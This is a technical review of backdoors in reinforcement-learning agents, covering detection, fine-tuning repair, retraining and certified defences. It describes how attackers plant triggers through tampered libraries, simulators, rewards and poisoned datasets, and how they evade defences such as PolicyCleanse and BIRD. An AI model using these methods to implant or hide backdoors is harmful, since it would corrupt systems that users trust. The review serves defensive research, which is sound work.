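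A designer can also limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for a different task, checking a learned function meant to show that a system will stay within safe limits. If the function is valid, the chance of any alarm during the episode is at most a level that the user chooses, such as 5%. None of the backdoor detectors described here has such a guarantee.

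### What should the agent do after an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if something better than the policy's action is available. Guo and Huang suggest a safe default action, and the activation study suggests handing a car over to a human driver, but neither tested these ideas. The obvious default can be the action the attacker wants. In Breakout, for example, "stay still" is a common target action for backdoors. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

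Engineers who build shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions, have the same problem. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that a shield needs a fallback policy whenever it rejects an action, and that users typically have to supply one for each application. Software can sometimes find a permitted action automatically, but only if someone has already written precise rules for what is permitted.

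The fallback must also take over early enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned controllers for radio networks, separates safe states from recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the system back to normal without leaving the safe limits. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from an obstacle, it is still in a safe state by this definition because it has not crashed, but it is no longer recoverable. If the detector waits for five steps at ten steps per second, the car travels another 10 metres before braking. The detector therefore has to start flagging the policy's actions at least 35 metres from the obstacle, or 60 metres if the fallback can brake only half as hard.

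Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, argues that researchers should judge a monitor together with the intervention it triggers, considering how common failures are and what each mistake costs. If one alarm in 13,000 is real and each handover to a human costs $1, responding to every alarm saves money only if it prevents more than $13,000 of damage when the alarm is real. That could be true of a car but not of a game-playing agent. The user would also need people willing to keep responding properly after thousands of false alarms.

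## Can fine-tuning remove the backdoor at less than the cost of new training?

A user who has a policy's weights can try to train the backdoor out of it, which would make a permanent wrapper unnecessary. But training changes a network only in response to the data it receives, and the user's data usually don't contain the trigger. The more successful methods therefore look for the trigger first, and their success is limited by how well they find it.

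### Why clean episodes leave the backdoor in place

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error on the training data. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the position of the ball and x₂ is a corner pixel that is 0 in every clean frame and 1 when the trigger is present. The update to w₂ is proportional to the neuron's error multiplied by x₂, so it is always 0 in clean training, and w₂ keeps the value the attacker gave it however long the training lasts. Networks that play Atari games usually reuse the same weights across the image, so clean training can change the weights that respond to a patch. But clean data doesn't train the network to ignore the patch, so the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes.

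Wang and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on their four backdoored agents, whose trigger is an opponent that stands still. They generated 1,000 normal episodes, trained each agent on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and then played 1,000 games. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Contest | No trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
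|---|---|---|---|
| Race (four-legged robots) | 49.9 | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Race (humanoids) | 47.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (humanoids) | 49.9 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1 | 10.9 | 22.5 |

Fine-tuning recovered 58% of the lost wins in the four-legged race and 67% in sumo, but only 21% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, and it made the humanoid racer worse. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by at most about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour without making the agent forget the losing one, because the trigger rarely appears in normal games. Opponents may occasionally pause in normal games, which could explain why fine-tuning helped at all.

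Fine-tuning works less well when the trigger is a patch, which never appears by chance. In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Atari agents in a clean environment. With the trigger present, the score rose from 19 to 21 in Space Invaders, from 150 to 173 in Qbert and from 146 to 159 in Seaquest. Without the trigger, the same agents scored 610, 13,488 and 1,719. In the paper's three two-player contests, fine-tuning changed the win rate with the trigger present by less than two percentage points.

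### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* describes a defence for two-player contests in which a new opponent learns to set off the backdoor. The suspect agent's weights stay fixed while the opponent trains with PPO. Each practice episode has two parts:

1. The opponent moves freely for 40 steps against a four-legged robot, or 10 against a humanoid. At each step, it earns the negative of the suspect agent's reward.
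2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps. If the suspect agent does abnormally badly during this time, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise a penalty of 1,000.

The second part helps to separate a backdoor from an ordinary setback, because a triggered agent keeps failing even against a motionless opponent, while a benign agent does well. For humanoids, failing means falling over. For four-legged robots, the researchers recorded the agent's negated return in 500 runs against a motionless opponent and set the failure threshold at the median plus 4 × 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). With a median of 100 and a deviation of 10, the threshold would be about 159.

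The starting position affects whether a given sequence of moves works, so the method trains many opponents from different random starts. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of attempts succeeded against four-legged robots and 36.6% against humanoids. At the 11.6% rate, a defender would need about 19 independent attempts for a 90% chance of finding a trigger. With enough attempts, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents in each contest.

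To remove the backdoor, the researchers correct recorded episodes in which the agent failed. For each recorded state, they search for the action that leads to the highest return from there and replace the agent's action with it. They then train the agent to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal episodes. Unlike the clean episodes in Wang's test, these training data include the right response to the trigger.

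With the same number of samples, this method beat Wang's plain fine-tuning by a modest margin of at least three percentage points in every contest. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues re-tested it on the humanoid race, where it closed about 41% of the gap between the triggered agent and a benign one. However, they fine-tuned on 50,000 state-action pairs, whereas one of the original experiments used 100,000 normal episodes for each humanoid contest, so the re-test may understate what the method can do with more data.

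An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the triggered agent fail more slowly. In all four contests, the researchers built an attack that escaped detection after 10 to 13 rounds of adjusting the losing behaviour. The agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack lost more than 19.6% of its effect. In every contest except the humanoid race, the triggered agent then failed about as rarely as a benign one. The defence therefore limits the harm an attacker can do even when it doesn't find the backdoor.

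### BIRD: using the agent's own value network

BIRD uses a side effect of reward poisoning to search for the trigger. An attacker who rewards the agent for obeying the trigger usually trains the agent's value network on the same rewards, so the network learns to predict a high return whenever the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues search for a change Δ to the observation that maximises the average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)), the network's predicted return for the altered observation. The real trigger should score highly because the network overestimates its return.

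Meaningless patterns could do well too, so the search penalises changes that are large or scattered. The penalty for scatter adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Nine pixels of brightness 1 on a black background get a penalty of 12 if they form a 3-by-3 square, but 36 if no two of them touch. The scatter penalty suits the compact patches in existing attacks, but it would make it harder to find a trigger spread thinly over the screen.

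The defence then checks whether the pattern does any harm. It runs the policy in the clean environment with and without Δ and calculates

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return.

BIRD flags the policy as backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower. If scores ranged from 0 to 300 and the pattern cut the agent's score from 298 to 8, φ would be −0.97. A clean agent's value network has not learned from false rewards, so a pattern it rates highly should improve the agent's play or make little difference.

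Chen and colleagues tested BIRD's detector on five backdoored and five clean policies for each task. They report F1 scores, which penalize both missed backdoors and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 1 on teams trained with COMA and 0.909 on Qbert, but only 0.667 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, the same score a defender would get by calling all ten policies backdoored.

An agent that has learned to ignore the reconstructed trigger may still respond to the real one if the two differ. But Chen and colleagues found that both triggers strongly activate many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore sets to zero the weights of the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. It then fine-tunes the whole network on the true rewards, with the reconstructed trigger present on some steps. On clean steps, a limit keeps the agent's action probabilities close to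 those of the original policy to preserve its normal performance.

Resetting the neurons made a large difference. The triggered score on Qbert was 12,694 with the reset and zero without it. The triggered win rate was 90.7% with the reset and 6.7% without it for the COMA teams, and 46.7% and 29.5% in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The complete method also raised the triggered score from 8 to 269 in Breakout and from 19 to 543 in Space Invaders. Space Invaders had the largest loss of clean performance among the nine tasks, about 13%.

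An attacker might try to protect the backdoor by spreading it over many weakly active neurons. Chen and colleagues trained Space Invaders agents with a penalty on large weights to produce this effect. BIRD still raised the agents' average score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, while their score without the trigger fell only from 582 to 563.

The independent re-test in *Plan2Cleanse* partly supports these results. BIRD recovered about 96% of the lost score in Pong using about 30,000 environment steps, but only 55% in Breakout using about 50,000.

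### SHINE: explaining past failures

SHINE first trains a statistical model on episodes recorded in the environment where the agent operates. The model predicts each episode's outcome from its steps and weights each step by its influence on that outcome. The most influential steps in failed episodes are the most likely to contain the trigger.

The second stage looks for the part of the observation that caused the agent's actions at those steps. It hides as much of the observation as possible while keeping the action the same. If a Pong agent makes the same bad move when it can see only nine pixels in the corner, those pixels are probably the trigger. To reduce false positives, SHINE discards candidate patches that cover too much of the screen, for example more than 5%.

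In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the reconstructed patches matched the real ones almost perfectly on three Atari games, with F1 scores of at least 0.997. Reducing the set of Pong episodes from the usual 100 failures and 900 successes to 20 failures and 180 successes lowered the F1 score slightly, to 0.978, and the repaired agent's score with the trigger present from 0.728 to 0.698. Finding the influential steps first was essential. When the researchers skipped this stage and explained every recorded step, the repaired agent scored 0.109 with the trigger and −0.023 without it.

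Once SHINE has a candidate trigger, it can sort the observations in new episodes into clean and triggered ones. It then fine-tunes the agent with PPO to earn more reward in the operating environment, subject to limits on how far its behaviour may change. SHINE measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a suspect policy π and a fine-tuned policy π̂, it is

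KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σₐ π(a|s) ln(π(a|s)/π̂(a|s)).

SHINE limits the average divergence to 0.01, both on the clean observations and on all observations together. If the suspect policy moves left or right with equal probability, a divergence of 0.01 allows the fine-tuned policy to move left up to about 57% of the time.

### What SHINE's theorem bounds

Let η(π) and η(π̂) be the clean returns of the suspect and fine-tuned policies. Theorem 2 in the SHINE paper states that

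|η(π) − η(π̂)| ≤ C · max KL(π ‖ π̂),

where the maximum is over the clean states that the suspect policy visits and C is a constant. The theorem limits how much fine-tuning can change the clean return. It does not show that the trigger has stopped working. For the triggered return, Yuan and colleagues rely on an older result about policy updates, which implies that the fine-tuned policy does at least as well in the operating environment as the suspect one. A tiny improvement that left the backdoor almost intact would also satisfy this condition.

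The inequality can't be right as written if C is fixed. Suppose an episode lasts one step, the reward is 1 for left and 0 for right, and the suspect policy chooses each half the time. Raising the probability of left to 57% increases the return by 0.07, with a divergence of 0.0099, so C must be at least 7. Raising it to only 51% increases the return by 0.01, with a divergence of 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. The required C grows without limit as the change shrinks. *BIRD* justifies its own limit on behaviour with the same kind of inequality.

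Using the square root of the divergence repairs the argument, but the guarantee is weak. With a divergence of 0.01 in every state, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the performance difference lemma gives a bound of about 707 on the change in return, but the largest possible return is 100. SHINE also limits only the average divergence, while the theorem concerns the maximum, so the policy could change a great deal in a few states. Keeping the new policy close to the old one is still a sensible way to preserve performance when the trigger is absent, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

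### Direct retraining compared with SHINE

If the trigger already appears in the operating environment, the user could keep training the agent there so that it learns from the rewards to ignore the trigger. Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with this direct retraining baseline, averaging each result over 1,000 games. The Atari figures are scores, and the rest are win rates in percent.

| Task | Untreated, clean | Untreated, triggered | Direct retraining, clean | Direct retraining, triggered | SHINE, clean | SHINE, triggered |
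|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 | −0.010 | 0.286 | 0.032 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| Breakout | 22.33 | 16.40 | 21.82 | 20.37 | 25.35 | 28.63 |
| Space Invaders | 685 | 108 | 723 | 639 | 835 | 833 |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.6 | 19.6 | 99.1 | 82.6 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Team trained with COMA | 96.3 | 62.0 | 96.9 | 88.9 | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 49.8 | 17.9 | 38.4 | 27.8 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
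| Sumo | 29.3 | 10.4 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| Race (four-legged robots) | 52.0 | 16.2 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

Direct retraining recovered 92% of the lost score in Space Invaders, 67% in Breakout and more than three quarters of the lost wins for both cooperative teams. Pong was an extreme case, where it recovered only 6% of the lost score and cut the clean score by more than half. Even in Pong, it did much better against a version of the attack that makes the agent act randomly instead of choosing one target action, scoring 0.412 with the trigger and 0.560 without it, compared with 0.530 and 0.574 for SHINE.

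In all eight tasks, SHINE outperformed direct retraining when the trigger was present, usually by a wide margin. Some of SHINE's gain comes from extra practice at the game. When Yuan and colleagues applied SHINE to a clean Breakout agent, the agent's score in the operating environment rose from 19.50 to 24.99. But extra practice can't explain all of SHINE's advantage over direct retraining, because direct retraining provides practice too.

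### How much of the evidence is independent?

Yu and colleagues compare BehaviorGuard with direct retraining, BIRD and SHINE on nine tasks. A dash marks a missing result.

| Task | Direct retraining, clean | Direct retraining, triggered | BIRD, clean | BIRD, triggered | SHINE, clean | SHINE, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 435 | 309 | 478 | 404 | 506 | 571 |
| Space Invaders | 762 | 752 | 626 | 653 | 880 | 952 |
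| Seaquest | – | – | 1,684 | 1,631 | – | – |
| Pong | 7.1 | 3.0 | – | – | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 37.3 | 27.7 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 47.2 |
| Sumo | 27.2 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 37.2 | 35.8 |
| Race (four-legged robots) | 48.9 | 37.4 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 45.2 |
| Team trained with QMIX | 98.6 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.7 | 82.3 | 91.2 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 |

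Most of these numbers are almost certainly conversions of earlier results rather than a second test of all three methods. In Breakout, the clean scores for the untreated agent, direct retraining and SHINE are each 19.94 times the scores in the SHINE paper. In sumo, the three clean win rates are each exactly 3.7 points higher than in that paper. The clean Breakout scores for BIRD and the untreated agent are each 1.494 times the scores originally reported with BIRD.

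In most of the triggered scores, each method also recovers the same share of lost performance as it did originally. In Breakout, BIRD recovers 90% in both papers and direct retraining recovers 67% in both. There are exceptions, including some Space Invaders scores and SHINE's triggered result in the four-legged race, but separate experiments would not produce so many exact matches. The table therefore adds little evidence that BIRD or SHINE works. Yu and colleagues may have wanted to put every method on the scale of their own agents. Their results for the projection defence match those in *BIRD* in the same way, so the two sets count as one test.

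Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, are the only other team to report testing SHINE on standard Atari attacks, and as noted earlier, they could not reproduce its results. They used the official code and tried several settings, but left SHINE out of their comparison and did not publish its scores. They implanted their backdoors with SleeperNets, a newer attack than the *TrojDRL* that SHINE's developers, Yuan and colleagues, used, so the failure may mean that SHINE is sensitive to how the attacker trained the agent. SHINE's Atari results rest mainly on its developers' own tests until someone else reproduces them.

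### What happens when the trigger is hard to find?

Yu and colleagues report that, against standard attacks, BIRD recovered an average of 88% of the lost performance and SHINE 107%. Both methods recovered less from reward-constrained and sequential attacks, which hide the signs the methods look for. They still recovered more than half of the lost performance, but not enough for a user to treat the agent as repaired.

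BIRD depends on a value network that the attacker supplies. Chen and colleagues recognise that an attacker could replace it with a benign one, which would not assign the trigger too high a value. An attack like InfrectroRL, which edits a finished policy without training, would probably have the same effect, because the original value network was never trained on poisoned rewards.

SHINE avoids the value network, but it can only begin after an attack, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for one can cause serious harm in very critical applications. A car company could not accept 20 crashes, even though 20 failures in Pong do little harm. SHINE and PolicyCleanse also rely on the reward to detect failures, so they could miss a backdoor that breaks safety limits without lowering the return.

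BIRD and SHINE both assume the attacker planted only one backdoor. If there are two with different triggers, removing one may leave the other in place. The user would then see a clear improvement and might wrongly conclude the agent was safe.

Cleaning an agent can sometimes activate a backdoor. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes an attack on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data instead of interacting with an environment. The backdoor stays hidden until the user makes the agent unlearn part of its training data. In three tests with an approximate unlearning method called TrajDeleter, the performance drop caused by the trigger grew by 14.4 to 35.7 percentage points, reaching 25.1% to 33.4%. This kind of unlearning removes the influence of chosen data, whereas PolicyCleanse teaches an agent new responses, so the result does not show that PolicyCleanse would activate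 a backdoor, but it does mean that users should test an agent again after any repair.

### What does fine-tuning offer, and what does it require?

A successfully fine-tuned policy runs as fast as the original. It needs no filter, monitor or simulator during operation, and it doesn't depend on an alarm being raised in time. The repair also stays with the policy when the user copies it to other machines. However, fine-tuning can change the agent's behaviour in situations unrelated to the trigger, so the user has to repeat any safety tests that the original policy passed. A wrapper that acts only after an alarm leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged unless there is a false alarm.

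Like training a new policy, fine-tuning requires an environment, a reward signal and computing power. It also requires the existing policy's weights, and some of the computing power goes to the trigger search. A user who lacks a simulator or a usable reward therefore can't fine-tune with these methods either. They mainly help users who lack only the computing power or the time to train a new policy.

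For those users, fine-tuning can save a lot of training. In the *Plan2Cleanse* tests, BIRD used 50,000 environment steps on Breakout, 1/1,600 of the 80 million training states that Kiourti and colleagues used for their Atari agents. SHINE saves much less. It runs for about 17 hours on one GPU, which Yuan and colleagues describe as within the normal range for training an agent on such benchmarks from scratch. On a small task, a user might as well train a new policy. SHINE would save more on a policy that took months to train, provided that the trigger search did not take just as long, but its developers tested it only on benchmark games and contests.

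Editing the weights directly might avoid further training. *ADE* (2026) describes a way to do this in agents that use a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions. The method removes the trigger's directions from the weights through which observations enter the model's internal state. In tests on simulated robots, one kind of backdoor made the model predict false rewards of 95 to 97 when the trigger appeared, and the edit reduced these to at most 0.25. Those triggers lay outside the range of normal data, as in the successful tests of the projection defence. The edit works like a projection built into the weights, so it may also fail against triggers that resemble normal observations.

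## Does training from scratch guarantee a clean agent?

A policy trained from fresh random weights does not inherit any backdoor in the old weights, even one that nobody has found. But if the attacker planted the backdoor by tampering with the training process, retraining can plant it again, depending on which parts of the old process the user keeps.

### What new training removes

Training a new policy is most useful against backdoors that exist only in the weights, such as those that InfrectroRL adds to a finished policy. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack against SHINE and BIRD. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the treated agents averaged −20.4 with SHINE and −19.9 with BIRD. In Breakout, they averaged 5 and 17 respectively. The same defences brought agents with ordinary *TrojDRL* backdoors to at least 20 in Pong and 275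 in Breakout. The *TrojDRL* results give SHINE some independent support, but neither method repaired the weights that InfrectroRL had edited.

A user who deletes the edited file and trains a new policy with trustworthy code and data doesn't need either defence to work. This also removes any second backdoor that a trigger search missed and any value network that the attacker prepared. The user has to discard the old policy completely, because a new policy trained on its demonstrations may learn its hidden behaviour.

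Training a new policy from scratch leaves the training code, simulator, reward source and recorded data unchanged. Researchers have shown that each of these can introduce a backdoor into the new policy.

### Tampered training code

Vyas and colleagues also hid a backdoor in a rollout buffer, the component of a training program that stores the agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. Most users download it as part of a library and never read its code. The tampered version alters some observations and rewards during training, so the policy learns to react to white pixels in a corner of the screen. The attacker needs no access to the user's scripts or computer.

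The table gives the results for this attack, TrojanentRL, on six Atari games.

| Game | Clean score, relative to a benign agent | Return lost with the trigger | Triggered steps with the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% |
| Qbert | 90% | 71% | 31% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% |
| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% |

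The attack always did damage but was not always well hidden. A user who knew what a good Seaquest agent scores might notice that this one scored a quarter less.

Vyas and colleagues say that the backdoor survives full retraining, even with a different network architecture. They infer this from the attack's design and did not test it by training a new policy to replace an infected one. The argument is convincing because a second run with the same tampered component repeats the attack. For the same reason, the backdoor stops coming back once the user installs a clean copy of the component. Until then, fine-tuning with BIRD or SHINE would also expose the policy to the tampered code again.

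A user could detect a tampered copy of a library by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, with that of a trusted release. This would not help if the attacker had corrupted the official release. Somebody would then have to review the code, or at least the changes since the last trusted version. Vyas and colleagues cite a library attack from outside reinforcement learning, in which installation software fetched a malicious package, torchtriton, in place of the genuine one.

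### Tampered simulators

Many robot simulators only receive actions and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a malicious simulator can still plant a backdoor in the agent, even if the reward function is correct. Their attack, Daze, doesn't read or change any rewards.

Daze relies on the fact that random actions do badly in almost every task. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps, so the agent earns less reward. The agent therefore learns from the user's own reward function to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger.

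Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if acting at random is never optimal, every optimal policy in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in the genuine task. Better training therefore makes the backdoor more reliable, and a high return in the genuine task is not evidence that the agent is clean.

They measured how often the agent took the attacker's action when the trigger appeared. For robots, coming close to that action also counted. The last two columns give returns without the trigger, averaged over five training runs.

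| Task | Attacker's action taken | Return, tampered simulator | Return, genuine simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Qbert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
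| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The trigger appeared on only 1% of training steps in the first three tasks and 0.3% in the Atari games. In the first three, it was an extra number in the observation, which is probably easier to learn than a real trigger. The Intersection and Waiter agents used depth-camera images, and the researchers transferred their policies to real robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated across the junction and crashed, and the waiter robot turned sharply and dropped the ball. The success rates come from simulation, not from these robot demonstrations.

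A tampered simulator also undermines defences that need clean data. If the user has no other environment, the projection defence may learn the trigger as part of normal variation, as it did when Uddin and colleagues contaminated a tenth of their calibration data.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because the user can inspect the code, but they warn that inspection is not infallible. Many simulators deliberately vary the physics and disturb the agent's actions to prepare it for the real world, and an attacker can hide tampering among these features. Another possible check is to switch off the random variation and run the same list of actions in two independent simulators. A sudden divergence could reveal a step where one simulator did not carry out the agent's action. But ordinary differences between simulators also grow over time, and an attacker could make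 the backdoor switch off along with the random variation.

### Tampered rewards and stored experience

An attacker with access to the training machine can change the rewards directly. A simple defence is to reject any reward that the environment could not have produced. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that two earlier attacks, *TrojDRL* and SleeperNets, inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 into Qbert, where the normal range is 0 to 1. When the researchers confined the rewards to the normal range, the attacks succeeded on only 23% and 56% of triggered steps. In Breakout, however, both attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

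The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward within the normal range and falsifies the stored record of what the agent did, so that the attacker's chosen action appears to have led to good results. At the higher of the two poisoning rates tested, it succeeded on 100% of triggered steps in five of seven environments, 93% in a network-security task and 62% in a simplified driving task.

The environment could keep its own log of actions and rewards on a separate machine, and any falsified record would then not match the log. According to *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, attacks of this kind often need malware that can alter the training computer's memory. A user who trains the new policy on a different, well-secured computer may therefore avoid the attack without knowing about it.

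### Poisoned datasets

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data that often comes from a public repository. If that data is poisoned, an agent trained from scratch starts with clean weights but learns from the same false records as the old one.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots and a driving task, giving each altered record a trigger, a harmful action and a high reward. The attack needed no access to the environment or the user's training process. They then trained agents with nine offline algorithms, none of which was immune. In normal runs, the agents performed on average only 3.4% worse than benign ones. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, their performance fell by 63% in Hopper, 54% in Half Cheetah, 65% in Walker2D and 47% in the driving task. Fine-tuning on clean data changed the triggered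 performance by between −0.9% and 8.1%.

The most effective offline algorithms are conservative: they avoid actions that are rare or absent in the data. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, still planted backdoors by using harmful actions that resemble the recorded ones. They poisoned 5% of each dataset, concentrating on the records that influence learning most. The table gives returns for three conservative algorithms (CQL, IQL and BCQ), first without the trigger and then with the trigger on every tenth step.

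| Task | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 → 452 | 1,429 → 141 | 2,035 → 372 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,726 → 2,873 | 4,672 → 2,395 | 4,607 → 3,288 |
| Hopper | 1,941 → 33 | 1,057 → 35 | 2,174 → 1,139 |

The damage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When Zhao and colleagues showed it every fiftieth step instead, the CQL agent in Walker2D still earned 3,176.

A checksum from the original publisher would reveal that somebody had altered a copy of the dataset, but not that the publisher had poisoned it. Gong and colleagues tried two standard methods for finding poisoned records, with average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 across the four tasks. Simpler checks might have done better against these attacks. Both attacks set certain sensor readings to fixed values, and precise measurements rarely repeat exactly, so counting repeated values could expose thousands of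 identical readings. A user who knows the reward formula could also recalculate the rewards and look for records where a poor action earned a high one. An attacker who expected the first check could add a little noise to the trigger, but the second would be harder to evade without making the harmful action less attractive to the agent.

### When the policy is bad all the time

Some poisoning badly degrades a policy even when the trigger is absent, whether or not the attacker intends it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the *BAFFLE* attack on a Hopper dataset with the CQL algorithm. A policy trained on the clean dataset earns a return of about 2,000, but the poisoned one earned 951 without the trigger and 29 with it. When they doubled the share of poisoned data in their own attack to 10%, the policy earned 937 without the trigger.

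A wrapper that removed the trigger completely would raise the return from 29 to 951, still less than half of what a good policy earns. As explained earlier, the guarantee for projection has the same limit. A monitor such as BehaviorGuard would treat the poor behaviour as normal, because it learns what is normal from the suspect policy. These defences have no good behaviour to recover, so the user needs a new policy, or fine-tuning extensive enough to relearn the task. New training will help only if the user also replaces or cleans the dataset.

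The user first has to recognise that the policy is bad. Published scores make that easy for Hopper, but a company with its own application may have nothing to compare it against.

### Voting among separately trained policies

A user who can't be sure a dataset is clean can train in a way that limits the influence of any small part of it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the recorded episodes into groups, trains a separate policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each episode to a group by its contents alone, so changing one episode does not move the others.

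Suppose 50 policies vote on a Breakout move, and ties go to "left". Each poisoned group can change at most one vote. The attacker does the most harm by switching votes from "left", the winner, to "right", the runner-up.

| Action | Original votes | After 7 switched votes | After 8 switched votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 29 | 22 | 21 |
| Right | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent still moves left after seven switches but not after eight. In general, the number of changes that cannot affect the action is

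K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ is the winner's vote, n₂ is the runner-up's, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here K = (29 − 15 − 0)/2 = 7. Adding or deleting an episode counts as one change. Replacing one counts as two, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups, so the vote can withstand seven additions or three replacements.

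The certificate applies to any observation, including one that contains a trigger. If at most seven changes separate the user's dataset from a clean one, a lead of 14 votes means training on the clean dataset would have produced the same action. The user can calculate this from the policies they have, without knowing which episodes are poisoned.

The certificate suits a dataset with many contributors, where an attacker may control only a few episodes. But even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can tolerate at most 25 changes, however large the dataset. The method therefore gives no guarantee against *BAFFLE*, which alters records at random. If 10% of records are altered, an episode of 1,000 steps will almost certainly include at least one of them, so practically every group would be poisoned.

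The vote is often close at critical moments, which makes those moments easier to attack, so Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from several recent steps. In their example, six policies split three to three, so changing a single policy can alter the action. Over the last seven steps the count is 36 to 6, and the action stays the same even if two policies change every vote. This works when the best action changes slowly, but it can make an agent react too late. The table gives clean returns for 50 policies trained with the DQN algorithm.

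| Game | Votes from the current step | Votes from the last four steps | Flexible window of up to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Highway (driving) | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

In Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving in one direction, the extra votes didn't reduce the return, but in Breakout, using the last four steps cut it by 75%. Each policy also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and the agent has to run all 50 networks at every step.

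Wu and colleagues can also certify a minimum return by searching every course of events the attacker could cause. This requires discrete actions and a deterministic environment. The search grows quickly, so they limited it to 75 steps in Breakout.

### Training with noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for discrete actions and a deterministic environment. Their method uses differential privacy, a technique originally designed to stop a trained model from revealing information about individual records. The training algorithm adds random noise to each weight update, which limits how much the finished policy can depend on any few records. The method certifies individual actions and the expected return.

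Let J be the expected return after training on clean data, b the largest possible return, and ε and δ two numbers that describe how far a given amount of poison can change the outcome of training. After training on the poisoned data, the expected return is at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ).

With J = 80, b = 100, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, the policy's return, averaged over the noise in training, is guaranteed to be at least 0.607 × 79.9, or about 48. More poison means a larger ε, and at ε = 1 the guaranteed return falls to about 29. The same bound applies to the triggered return, because it holds for any bounded score of the finished policy. Here J is the triggered return of a policy trained on clean data, which should be close to its clean return if the trigger is a small patch.

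Liu and colleagues report guaranteeing at least half of the original performance with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. That limit covers Zhao's 5% but not the 10% in *BAFFLE*. Half of the original performance would be a large improvement on the 33 points that Zhao's triggered Hopper agent earned, though it might still be unacceptable in a car. J is also the return of a policy trained with noise, which may be lower than an ordinary policy's return even without poisoning.

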